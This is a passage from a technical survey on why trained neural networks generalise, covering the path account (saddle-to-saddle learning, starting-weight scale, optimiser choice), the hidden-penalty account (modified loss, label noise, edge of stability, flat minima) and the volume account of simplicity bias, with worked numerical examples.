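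A similar law holds in much larger networks. Vardi cites a proof that in ReLU networks, among others, gradient flow conserves the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers. If all the weights start small, the layers therefore stay roughly balanced. In linear networks, a stricter form of balance applies to whole weight matrices. A perfectly balanced pair of matrices has the smallest total squared weights of any pair that computes the same map. Braun and colleagues found that solutions with the smallest weights have hidden layers that reflect the task. Starting with small weights can therefore give a linear network a task-related representation without an explicit penalty on large weights.

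The two-weight network also shows when a pattern is learned. Let p = ab, and start with a = b and a small product p = u. The equations for a and b then give

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

This is logistic growth. While p is small it grows exponentially at rate 2s, and it levels off as it approaches s. The solution is

p(t) = s / (1 + ((s − u)/u) exp(−2st))

The product reaches s/2 when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

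t = ln((s − u)/u) / (2s)

With u = 0.001, this time is about 1.04 for the stronger pattern (s = 4) and 3.45 for the weaker one (s = 1). When the stronger pattern is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 0.8% of its final size.

A single-layer model, f(x) = wx, learns every pattern at the same relative rate. Its weight follows dw/dt = s − w, so from a start at zero each pattern is half learned at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever its strength s. A two-layer model learns strong patterns first because it multiplies two small weights, which makes the beginning slow, and a strong pattern gets through that slow phase sooner.

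### Learning in steps

A linear network with wide layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, can learn many patterns at once. Each pattern links a direction in the input to a direction in the output, and its strength s measures how closely the two vary together in the data. Simon and colleagues credit Saxe and colleagues (2014) with the exact solution for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights aligned with the task. Under these conditions, each pattern follows a logistic curve independently of the others. If the strengths differ enough and the starting weights are small, the loss falls in steps, with a long plateau before each drop.

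The plateaus occur near saddle points. At a saddle the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. In the two-weight network with positive s, (0, 0) is a saddle because the loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Small initial weights are close to this point, so the gradient is small and progress is slow at first.

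Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why later plateaus should correspond to networks simpler than the full one. Their units are hidden neurons in an ordinary layer, image filters in a convolutional network and attention heads in a transformer. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical and act as one unit. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. A wide network can therefore behave exactly like a narrower one. The best solution of the narrower network is usually a saddle of the wider one, since the extra units could still lower the loss. Training from small initial weights tends to pass close to a series of these saddles, bringing in one or a few more units each time.

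The architecture determines whether the data or the random start sets the order in which a network learns patterns. In linear networks the order comes from the strengths of the patterns, and if all the strengths are equal, the network learns everything together after a single plateau. In simplified attention layers the starting weights also matter, because growth near zero is faster than exponential. In the simplest example, dv/dt = v², if one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still below 0.04. Under exponential growth, the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1. A slight advantage in the random start can therefore decide which attention head learns a pattern first. Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations that adding heads shortens the plateaus, because some heads then start with almost equal weights, and found that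 widening a linear network has little effect.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn the same picture into a procedure that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss. They divide the hidden neurons of a two-layer network into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and alternate between two phases:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that best matches the network's remaining error, while its weights slowly grow. The phase ends when one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output.
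2. That neuron joins the active ones, which together reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant neurons start turning towards the new one.

In this picture, a feature is whatever best explains the error that earlier features left. The predictions closely matched training in linear networks, simplified transformers and networks that learn modular addition. Kunin and colleagues proved that the procedure becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights. There is still no general proof.

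Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analysed how deep ReLU networks escape the first saddle, at zero weights. They proved that along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ, which is the strength of its main pattern, is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. The ratio is at least 2 at layer 16, so deeper layers begin by carrying mainly one pattern. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the movement from saddle to saddle through the rest of training as an open problem for deeper networks.

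### Simple statistics before complex ones

Ordinary networks rarely show such clean steps, but they do seem to learn simple things first. Theodosis describes an experiment that tracked how much of a network's performance a linear classifier could account for. Early in training, the classifier accounted for all of it. This stopped being true only when the classifier was close to the best accuracy that any linear model could reach.

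Other work describes the order in which networks learn statistics of the data. The simplest statistic is the average value of each input, such as the brightness of a pixel. Correlations between pairs of inputs come next, followed by relations among three or more. A network that had learned only averages and pairwise correlations couldn't tell a photograph of a dog from random noise with the same averages and correlations. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) argues that networks learn the simpler statistics first, and *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) extends the idea to transformers. Zhang, Saxe and Latham cite Refinetti and colleagues (2023) among earlier observations that networks learn increasingly complex functions.

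These findings fit the path account, but they don't show that saddles are responsible. Low-order statistics may be the strongest patterns in natural data, and many training methods could then learn them first. Better evidence for the role of the gradient comes from tasks with no simple statistics to learn.

One such task is parity. The inputs are d random values of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of some hidden subset of them. If the subset has more than one member, no single input is correlated with the label. Theodosis shows that about 4d ReLU units are enough to compute the answer, and that ordinary algebra can recover the subset from about 2d examples. Yet the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with d, because the gradient gives almost no direction towards such a network. The part of the squared gradient that depends on the hidden subset is typically only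 about 2⁻ᵈ of the whole, or one part in a billion for d = 30.

### Small and large starting weights

The scale of the starting weights affects how much the features change during training. When the two-weight network starts at (10, 0), a moves only from 10 to about 10.0005 as b rises from 0 to 0.1, so the hidden activity ax is nearly fixed and the network fits the data almost entirely by changing the output weight. It also no longer learns strong patterns before weak ones. The general equation dp/dt = (a² + b²)(s − p) is close to dp/dt = 100(s − p) here, so strong and weak patterns take about the same time to reach half their size.

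Researchers call training "lazy" when the network's features stay nearly fixed and "rich" when they change substantially. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 hidden units trained to imitate one with three hidden units, varying only a constant that multiplies the output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the three directions used by the target network. The weights hardly moved when the multiplier was 30, even though the loss fell. In the lazy case, each weight needs to change so little that the network is almost linear in its parameters, and its features stay close to the random ones it started with.

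The scale can also change the function the network learns. Suppose that in the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ each weight is a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α. The model's output then starts at zero for any α. Vardi reports that gradient flow in such a model finds the solution whose weights wᵢ have the smallest sum of squares if α is very large, and the smallest sum of absolute values if α is close to zero.

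For the training example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, these are (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). Solving the equations for α = 0.1 gives about (0.16, 2.42), which puts little weight on the first input. Because growth is multiplicative from a small start, the second weight, which has the larger gradient, grows faster and accounts for most of the fit before the first has grown much.

In classification, the starting weights stop affecting the solution only in the limit of infinite training. Vardi cites an analysis of diagonal networks in which training stops at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰. If the starting weights are large enough relative to that loss, they still determine which kind of solution the network reaches.

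Neither extreme describes ordinary training well. In simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, larger starting weights gradually shortened the plateaus, and at intermediate scales the network still learned roughly from simple to complex. They expect no such sequence from large random starting weights, and probably none in general for networks with tanh units. The smooth S-shaped response of tanh units breaks the correspondence between a simple pattern and a narrower network.

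### Other optimisers

If the path selects the solution, an optimiser that takes a different path should reach a different solution. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, so all the weights tend to move by similar amounts even if their gradients differ greatly. With one training example, whose input is (1, 2) and label is +1, gradient descent starting from zero weights moves them in the direction (1, 2), while Adam moves them in the direction (1, 1). Both solutions classify the example correctly but assign the new input (3, −2) to opposite classes.

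*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. Adam also maximises a margin, but the size of the weights is measured by the largest weight instead of the sum of squares. The proof leaves out a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that programs add to Adam's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the gradients become much smaller than the constant. Zhang, Zou and Cao argue that practical training rarely lasts that long, so the version without the constant is more realistic.

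Their analysis uses the full training set at every step, and random batches can change the result. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, given one example at a time, converges to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026), Li, Tang and Zou found similar effects in a family of methods that includes simplified relatives of Adam. They could guarantee the full-batch margin without momentum only when using full batches. Small batches come close to that margin with momentum, and the gap shrinks as the batches grow or the momentum increases. The claim that noise is secondary is better supported for plain SGD than for the optimisers that train most large models.

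Muon, a newer optimiser, changes the order of learning by adjusting the update to each weight matrix so that all the patterns in the update have equal strength. In a simplified version of the two-weight network, a and b would both grow at a constant rate of 1 and reach √s at time √s. The weaker pattern, with s = 1, would finish at t = 1, before the stronger one, with s = 4, at t = 2. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, derive the same dependence on strength for deep linear networks.

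They then tested whether the order affects the representation. They built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through one shared hidden layer of 64 units. Every combination posed the same task, to map four symbols to four fixed vectors, but each kind of input encoded the symbols differently. They trained the network on 14 of the 49 combinations, and both SGD and a simplified Muon fitted these perfectly. The SGD network also solved the other 35, and its shared layer used about four dimensions, as many as the task needs. The simplified Muon network failed on the unseen combinations and used many more dimensions, which suggests that it had memorised each training combination separately.

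Both had the same data, architecture and final training loss, so this is strong evidence that the path can determine the representation. The evidence comes from a small linear network designed to have a simple shared structure, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in language models.

### Predictions about features, and the limits of the proofs

The account predicts that a network with small starting weights will learn features in order from strongest to weakest in the data, with each new feature fitting the error left by the earlier ones. Changing the scale of the starting weights or the optimiser should change the features even if the final loss is the same. Changing the batch noise under plain SGD should affect them much less.

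This partly explains why features track regularities. A real regularity usually affects many examples, so it produces a stronger pattern than the quirks of single examples do. Simon and colleagues mention the hypothesis that learning strong patterns first helps networks generalise by separating signal from noise.

But a strong pattern may not be the useful one. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the shape of the digit for longer than Muon did, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher than Muon's. When the pixel was bright enough, SGD learned it first and did worse than Muon. A preference for strong patterns therefore helps only if the useful pattern is also the strong one, and the path account doesn't explain why that should be common.

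The account's main weakness is that its exact results cover only simple models. Vardi cites a proof that even for regression with a single ReLU neuron, there is no nontrivial function of the weights such that gradient flow always ends at the solution that minimises it. For linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix, researchers first conjectured that descent minimises a particular norm. Later work refuted this and suggested that descent approximately minimises the number of independent patterns in the matrix instead. For a realistic network, nobody can yet use the starting weights and the data to predict the solution without running the training.

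## The hidden-penalty account: finite, noisy steps change the loss being minimised

Gradient flow is an idealisation, because real training takes finite steps and usually computes them from batches. On the hidden-penalty account, these departures act like an extra term in the loss. SGD then follows gradient flow on a slightly different function, the modified loss, which can differ between two solutions that fit the data equally well.

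### Deriving the modified loss

Take a single parameter θ again. One step of gradient descent moves it by −ηL′. Gradient flow running for a time η covers almost the same distance, but it keeps adjusting to the slope on the way, so it moves by

−ηL′ + ½η²L″L′

plus smaller terms. To remove the difference, add a term ηR to the loss that the flow follows. This adds −η²R′ to the movement, so the flow ends where gradient descent does if R′ = ½L″L′. The derivative of (L′)² is 2L″L′, which gives R = ¼(L′)² and the modified loss

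L + (η/4)(L′)²

For L = ½hθ² with ηh = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow on L multiplies θ by 0.9048, and gradient flow on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003.

Barrett and Dherin derived this result for any number of parameters in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020), with the squared length of the gradient in place of (L′)². Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended it to batches. They assumed that SGD uses every example once per pass through the data, and showed that the average endpoint of a pass, over all orders of the batches, lies close to gradient flow on

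L(θ) + (η/4) E‖g(θ)‖²

Here g is the gradient on one batch and E is the average over the batches. The penalty arises because SGD computes each batch's gradient after some of the other batches have moved the parameters, which changes that gradient. Averaged over all orders, these changes match the ones under gradient flow, except that SGD leaves out the change in each batch's gradient caused by that batch's own step. The missing changes add up to the penalty.

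In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) call this term an entropy. The name "gradient-size penalty" avoids confusion with the entropy in the free energy. The penalty is the sum of two parts, one proportional to the squared size of the full-data gradient and the other to the variance of the gradient noise. The variance is proportional to 1/B, so when noise dominates, the strength of the penalty depends on η/B. The temperature in the annealing account depends on the same ratio, so experiments that vary only η/B can't distinguish the two accounts.

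Annealing, though, relies on random motion that differs from run to run, while the penalty shifts the average path. Batch noise largely cancels over a shuffled pass through the data, so the remaining random spread is of the same order in η as the shift, and Smith and colleagues expect this spread to matter less than researchers usually suppose.

The derivation requires η times the number of batches per pass to be small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". This product is about 24 at the best learning rate in their main experiment, so the formula needs support from experiments.

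### Adding the penalty by hand

In that experiment, Smith and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR10 in batches of 32 for 6,400 passes through the data. With the ordinary loss, test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 1/64, 16 times the rate that gave the best training accuracy. They then fixed the rate at 1/512 and added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with an adjustable coefficient in place of η. This clearly raised test accuracy, and the best coefficient was also 1/64. With the penalty included, the same learning rate gave the best training and test accuracy, so large steps had lost most of their special benefit.

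Another experiment separated the penalty from the temperature by taking n steps of size η/n on each batch instead of one step of size η. To first order, the combined step and the temperature stay the same, but the penalty is n times weaker. After 400 passes, the best test accuracy was 93.5% for n = 1 and 88.8% for n = 16, even though training with n = 16 made 16 times as many updates. Training with a larger n also became unstable at smaller individual steps, which limited the penalty further.

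The temperature formula predicts no such drop. But the two procedures match only when η is small, so the result is stronger evidence against that formula than against annealing in general. The evidence also comes from one kind of network, trained on small image datasets.

*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) carries out the same kind of analysis for Adam and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum.

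### One function, many arrangements

Like gradient noise, the penalty vanishes when a network fits every example exactly. Noisy labels prevent an exact fit, so the penalty can differ between solutions.

Take the two-weight network f(x) = abx with x = 1, and let the target at each step be 1 + ε, where ε is fresh noise with mean zero and variance σ². The solutions for the average target form the curve ab = 1. On this curve the output misses the current target by −ε, so the gradient is −εb for a and −εa for b. Its expected squared size is σ²(a² + b²), and the penalty is

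(η/4)σ²(a² + b²)

The sharpness, meaning the largest curvature of the loss, is also a² + b² at these solutions. Gradient descent is stable there only if the sharpness is below 2/η, which gives each solution a maximum learning rate:

| Weights (a, b) | Output | Hidden activity | a² + b² | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.25) | x | 4x | 16.06 | 0.12 |
| (2, 0.5) | x | 2x | 4.25 | 0.47 |
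| (1, 1) | x | x | 2 | 1 |

All three networks compute the same function, so they do equally well on new inputs. But the penalty at (4, 0.25) is eight times the penalty at (1, 1), so SGD drifts along the curve towards (1, 1), which changes the weights but not the function.

*Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule that determines the speed of this drift. Each SGD step multiplies a² − b², which gradient flow would conserve, by 1 − η²r², where r is the error on the current example. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, halving a² − b² takes roughly 7,000 steps. Near (4, 0.25), the average error in ab shrinks by 16% at every step. SGD therefore fits the data much faster than it reduces a² − b². Without label noise, r goes to zero and a² − b² stops changing.

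### Label noise in larger networks

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues proved a general version for networks with smooth units and a squared-error loss in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2020). With label noise, SGD settles only at weights that fit the data exactly and, among such weights, locally minimise a penalty. The penalty is the squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples, and it measures how much the outputs would change if the weights moved slightly. In a one-layer model, f(x) = w·x, the penalty is the same for every w, so the effect needs at least two trainable layers.

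In three small problems, Blanc and colleagues found that a lower penalty goes with a simpler model. They first fitted a two-layer ReLU network to 12 points on a plane. Five random starts without label noise gave five different wiggly curves, while ten with noise all gave curves that ran almost straight from point to point. In one run with noise, the network reached nearly zero error, then its curve slowly shortened to about 4.3, compared with 5.2 for a run without noise. When the data came from a matrix with few independent patterns, SGD with label noise recovered the matrix, while SGD without noise fitted the measurements but got the rest of the matrix wrong. For a two-layer network trained on one example, they proved that at the points where SGD can settle, the active hidden units are of at most two kinds, however wide the network is.

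*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) allows larger steps and follows the drift over long distances. For small η, the penalty is proportional to the sum of all the curvatures. For larger η, it grows faster than the curvature and becomes infinite as a curvature approaches 2/η. At η = 0.1, the full penalty is about twice the small-step estimate at (4, 0.25), but only 5% higher at (1, 1). Momentum of 0.9 makes the penalty ten times stronger, just as it makes the temperature ten times higher.

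They also returned to the bad solutions reached by first memorising random labels. Their ResNet18 started with a perfect fit to the CIFAR10 training set and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay there, because its gradients are close to zero. When the researchers randomly flipped labels with probability 0.2 during training, the network left the bad solution and its test accuracy came within one percentage point of a normal run's. Another network, which began at 76% after full-batch training from a random start, matched the normal run's accuracy. In both cases test accuracy rose as the total curvature fell.

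This shows that noise can move a network out of a bad region if the noise persists at the solution. It is weaker evidence about ordinary SGD, because the researchers added the noise. Blanc and colleagues suggest that data which are hard to fit might have a similar effect. Text may be such data, because the same words can have many continuations. But ordinary batch noise doesn't always act like a fixed penalty, because Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which SGD circulates forever instead of descending any modified loss.

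### The edge of stability

Large steps can also rule out sharp solutions without any noise. A learning rate of 0.1 allows a sharpness of up to 20, so gradient descent can settle at (4, 0.25), but a rate of 0.2 allows only 10. Starting at (4, 0.26) with a rate of 0.2 and a fixed target of 1, gradient descent overshoots the valley by more at each step, and the loss climbs from 0.0008 to about 17. The eighth step happens to land in a much flatter part of the valley, and the weights converge to about (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is 2.4. Starting at (4, 0.27) leads to a different flat solution.

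In real networks the sharpness usually starts below the limit and rises to meet it. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a typical run of a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR10, using all of that data at every step. The learning rate was 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness reached it after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing along the sharpest direction, and the loss went up, until the sharpness suddenly fell below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle kept repeating while the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability, and Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning. Researchers have not yet explained why the sharpness rises in the first place.

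The fall in sharpness has an explanation. Let S(θ) be the sharpness, u the sharpest direction and x the current displacement along u from the middle of the valley. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

with all three terms evaluated at the middle. The second term drives the swings. It changes sign with x, so it averages out. The third term is the same on both sides of the valley, and a step against it lowers the sharpness. Larger swings therefore push the parameters towards flatter regions, which in turn makes the swings smaller.

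Cohen and colleagues average over the swings to get a smooth path, the central flow:

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½v∇S)

Here v is the variance of the swings. While the sharpness S is below its limit of 2/η, v is zero and the formula reduces to gradient flow. When S reaches the limit, v takes the one value that stops S from rising further. The central flow therefore behaves like gradient flow inside the region where S is at most 2/η, and moves along the boundary when it reaches it. The learning rate η sets both the speed of training and the size of this region.

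The central flow accurately predicted the path of the weights, the variance of the swings and the smoothed loss curve for six kinds of network, including convolutional networks and transformers. The gradient-size penalty was much less accurate, improving slightly on gradient flow below the limit and failing at the edge, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. The one-parameter example shows why. If ηh = 1.6, each step multiplies θ by −0.6 and so moves it to the other side of the minimum, which no smooth flow on a line can do.

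The hidden curvature penalty also speeds up training in RMSProp, which adapts its step sizes to the curvature, because the penalty leads the method to regions where it can take larger steps. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from their equations, the flow entered sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly.

The theory from Cohen and colleagues covers gradient descent and two versions of RMSProp. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extended it to momentum, Adam and Adam's common variant AdamW. Its flows followed the real optimisers through the transition to the edge of stability. All of this work uses the full data at every step. Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that batch noise holds curvature down even more strongly, but say it is unclear whether SGD oscillates around any single smooth path. Their central flow is also less accurate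 for very large learning rates, for ReLU networks and for the usual classification loss.

### Sparser solutions and collapsing neurons

Noise that disappears by the end of training can still bias plain SGD. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied the model in which each weight is a difference of two squares. In this model, a smaller starting scale α gives a sparser solution, with more of the weights near zero. They proved, for a continuous-time version of SGD, that noise has the same effect as lowering α. The size of the reduction depends on the training loss added up over the whole run, so slower convergence gives a stronger bias towards sparse solutions.

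In the earlier example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the gradient-flow solution from (0.16, 2.42) to about (0.016, 2.49). Pesme and colleagues tested the effect of noise on a larger problem, with 40 examples and 100 weights, only five of them nonzero in the true answer. SGD came closer to the true weights than gradient descent at every starting scale they tried. Noise therefore changes which function the model learns here, although it is secondary in the path account.

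Noise can also remove whole neurons. If all of a neuron's weights are zero, they stay at zero under SGD for most common activation functions, and two identical neurons in the same layer stay identical, whatever the batches contain. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (*Stochastic Collapse*, 2023) showed that noise can pull a nearby network towards these states.

To see how, suppose each step multiplies a small weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. On average the weight grows by 5% per step. But one factor of each kind gives 0.9, so after 100 steps the weight in a typical run is only about 0.5% of its original size. The average still grows because the weight becomes enormous in a few lucky runs. Near zero, gradient noise acts in a similar way, because both the gradient and the noise are proportional to the distance from zero. For a single parameter, Chen and colleagues found that noise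 draws it to zero if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where D measures the strength of the noise and is proportional to η/B. With enough noise, this holds even if L″(0) is negative, so SGD can settle at a saddle or a local maximum. In the path account, training leaves saddles by activating more neurons, so strong noise works in the opposite direction.

Chen and colleagues found vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks. They showed in a linear model that this collapse can improve generalisation, and they used it to explain why a long initial period of training at a high learning rate often helps. However, useful neurons can collapse too, even when this raises the training loss.

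### Balanced gradients

Multiplying a by a constant and dividing b by the same constant doesn't change the two-weight network's output, but it does change the gradient-size penalty. The penalty therefore breaks this symmetry, which is why the network ends at equal weights. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the penalty breaks almost every continuous symmetry of the loss, except for some that act like rotations. It doesn't break discrete symmetries, such as swapping two neurons.

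For a deep ReLU network, they proved that at any local minimum of the modified loss, the batch gradients have the same mean squared size in every layer. The same balance holds between the gradients for each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. An explicit penalty on large weights instead favours equal total squared weights in neighbouring layers, and with both penalties the solution lies between the two.

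The two kinds of balance can produce different representations. Suppose a hidden unit with activity ux feeds four outputs, each with target x and equal label noise. Balanced gradients require u = 1 and four output weights of 1, while balanced weights require u ≈ 1.41 and four output weights of about 0.71. The network computes the same function either way, but its hidden activity is 41% larger when the weights are balanced. Ziyin and colleagues use the same balance conditions to derive a theorem about when separately trained linear networks share a representation.

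In a small ReLU network, the gradients became more balanced as the penalty fell, but their balance showed no such relation to the training loss. In a ResNet18, the batch gradients grew when the researchers lowered the learning rate partway through training. A weaker penalty would have this effect, and they argue that nothing else explains it. But a lower learning rate also raises the sharpness limit, so the edge of stability might also explain it.

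Ziyin and colleagues conclude that conservation laws are a questionable basis for understanding SGD because they hold only for infinitely small steps. That conclusion is too strong when the noise is weak. In the two-weight example, the conserved quantity took thousands of steps to halve even with very noisy labels, and with a perfect fit it would stop changing.

### The dispute over flat minima

Sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises. The balanced and lopsided versions of the two-weight network make the same predictions but differ greatly in sharpness, and the same kind of rescaling can make a solution of a ReLU network as sharp as one likes without changing its predictions. Many researchers have proposed that flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones, and Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*.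 Ziyin and colleagues extended the argument to other stretching symmetries.

Defenders of flatness can reply that SGD doesn't arrive at arbitrary rescalings. Among all pairs of weights with ab = s, the lowest sharpness is 2|s|, which depends only on the function. If noise moves the weights towards the flattest version of each function, sharpness at the end of training may be informative even though sharpness in general is not. The results of Damian and colleagues fit this reply. So does the finding that wider solutions of a small image classifier had lower test error, described under the annealing account.

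Broader tests have been less favourable. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested mainly transformers, using sharpness measures that don't change when a network's weights are rescaled. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution. If the learning rate affects both sharpness and accuracy, the two can be correlated in some experiments even if neither causes the other.

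SGD may not even tend towards flat solutions. Ziyin and colleagues solved a two-layer linear network exactly and found that the gradient-size penalty selects the flattest solution if the labels are equally noisy for all outputs, but can select a very sharp one if they aren't. Suppose the network has to copy two uncorrelated inputs of equal variance to two outputs, and the label noise has variance 1 on one output and 0.01 on the other. By their formula, the total curvature is about 18.7 at the selected solution, compared with 8 at the flattest. They expect such imbalance in language, where some words are far more predictable than others. The equal-noise result fits the results of Damian and colleagues, who added noise of the same strength to every label.

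### Penalties and learned features

The hidden-penalty account makes clearer predictions about how a network arranges its features than about which features it learns. More label noise, or a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size, should even out the gradients between layers, merge or remove redundant neurons, and make the result depend less on the starting point. The theory of the edge of stability adds little here, because Cohen and colleagues treat the loss as a black box and say their theory doesn't explain how the sharpness penalty affects learning.

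The gradient-size penalty may partly explain why features track regularities. Gradient noise is small when different batches produce similar gradients. A feature that helps on many examples should make these gradients similar, while features that memorise single examples should make them differ. The penalty would then favour features that help on many examples. No theorem establishes this for realistic networks, and the penalty is zero at any perfect fit, including one that memorises the examples.

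The experiments so far don't settle the question either. When Smith and colleagues replaced large steps with an explicit penalty, they compared the networks' accuracy but not their hidden layers. Comparing the features of the two kinds of network would show whether the penalty also leads to the same representations as large steps.

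## The volume account: simple solutions occupy more of parameter space

According to the volume account, most of the selection happens before training, through the way a network's parameters map to functions, rather than through noise, starting points or hidden penalties in the training procedure. Its proponents argue that random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that the solutions found by training mostly reflect this bias.

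### Random parameters favour simple functions

Many parameter settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. As a rough picture, suppose a function requires k of the parameters to lie in a particular tenth of their range and leaves the others free. Random parameters then give this function with probability 10⁻ᵏ. A function with 10 such requirements is 10²⁰ times as probable as one with 30.

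Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured these differences in a very small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), a formula with no adjustable constants.

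By this formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. If the formula holds for every rank, the most and least common functions differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude, and half of all draws come from the most common one in every 18 quintillion functions. Ten billion draws can confirm the formula over at most about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest is extrapolation.

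The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low if a standard method can compress the list of 128 outputs well. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. A general bound from information theory predicts this pattern:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random parameters give the function f, and K(f) is roughly the length of its shortest description. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper limit on P(f). The bound rules out functions that are both common and complicated, but it doesn't prove that a network is biased towards simple functions, so the evidence for that bias comes from experiments. In one experiment, a four-layer convolutional network with random parameters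 labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images, and again the more probable labellings were simpler.

Because simple solutions occupy more of parameter space, solutions that generalise fill a large volume when the function to be learned is simple. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats the large volume as a consequence of the bias towards simplicity, not as a separate explanation.

### From volume to a guarantee

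Let P be the probability that random parameters fit all n training labels. Suppose that training picks among the perfectly fitting functions with the same relative probabilities as random drawing would. For a task with two classes, a standard theorem then says that with 95% probability over the choice of training set, the average error E on new inputs satisfies

−ln(1 − E) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(40n)) / (n − 1)

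With n = 10,000 and P = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the error is at most 9.6%. If the labels are random, P is typically at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the examples and their probabilities add up to 1. The bound is then about 50%, no better than guessing. The same network can therefore have a useful guarantee on structured labels but not on random ones. Classical theory failed to provide this for the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues.

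Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P for larger networks with an approximation that treats the networks' outputs as jointly normally distributed. The resulting error bounds were fairly tight and followed the true error on MNIST and CIFAR10.

The theorem relates generalisation to a function's probability under random parameters, so simplicity matters only because the probable functions are simple. This partly fills the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues found in appeals to Occam's razor, but only if the functions to be learned are simple too. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the small network on complicated target functions, it generalised badly.

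The guarantee also depends on which solutions SGD tends to find. Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assume that it samples almost uniformly from the parameters that fit the training data perfectly. Other researchers have tested this by comparing SGD with random sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues don't deny that SGD may help generalisation, but they cite results in which full-data gradient descent generalised within a few percentage points of SGD.

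### Measuring the volume around a solution

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a more precise way to compare volumes. Classical statistics usually assumes that different parameters give different predictions and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best parameters. Neural networks violate both assumptions, so statisticians call them singular. The two-weight network, for example, has a curve of equivalent solutions.

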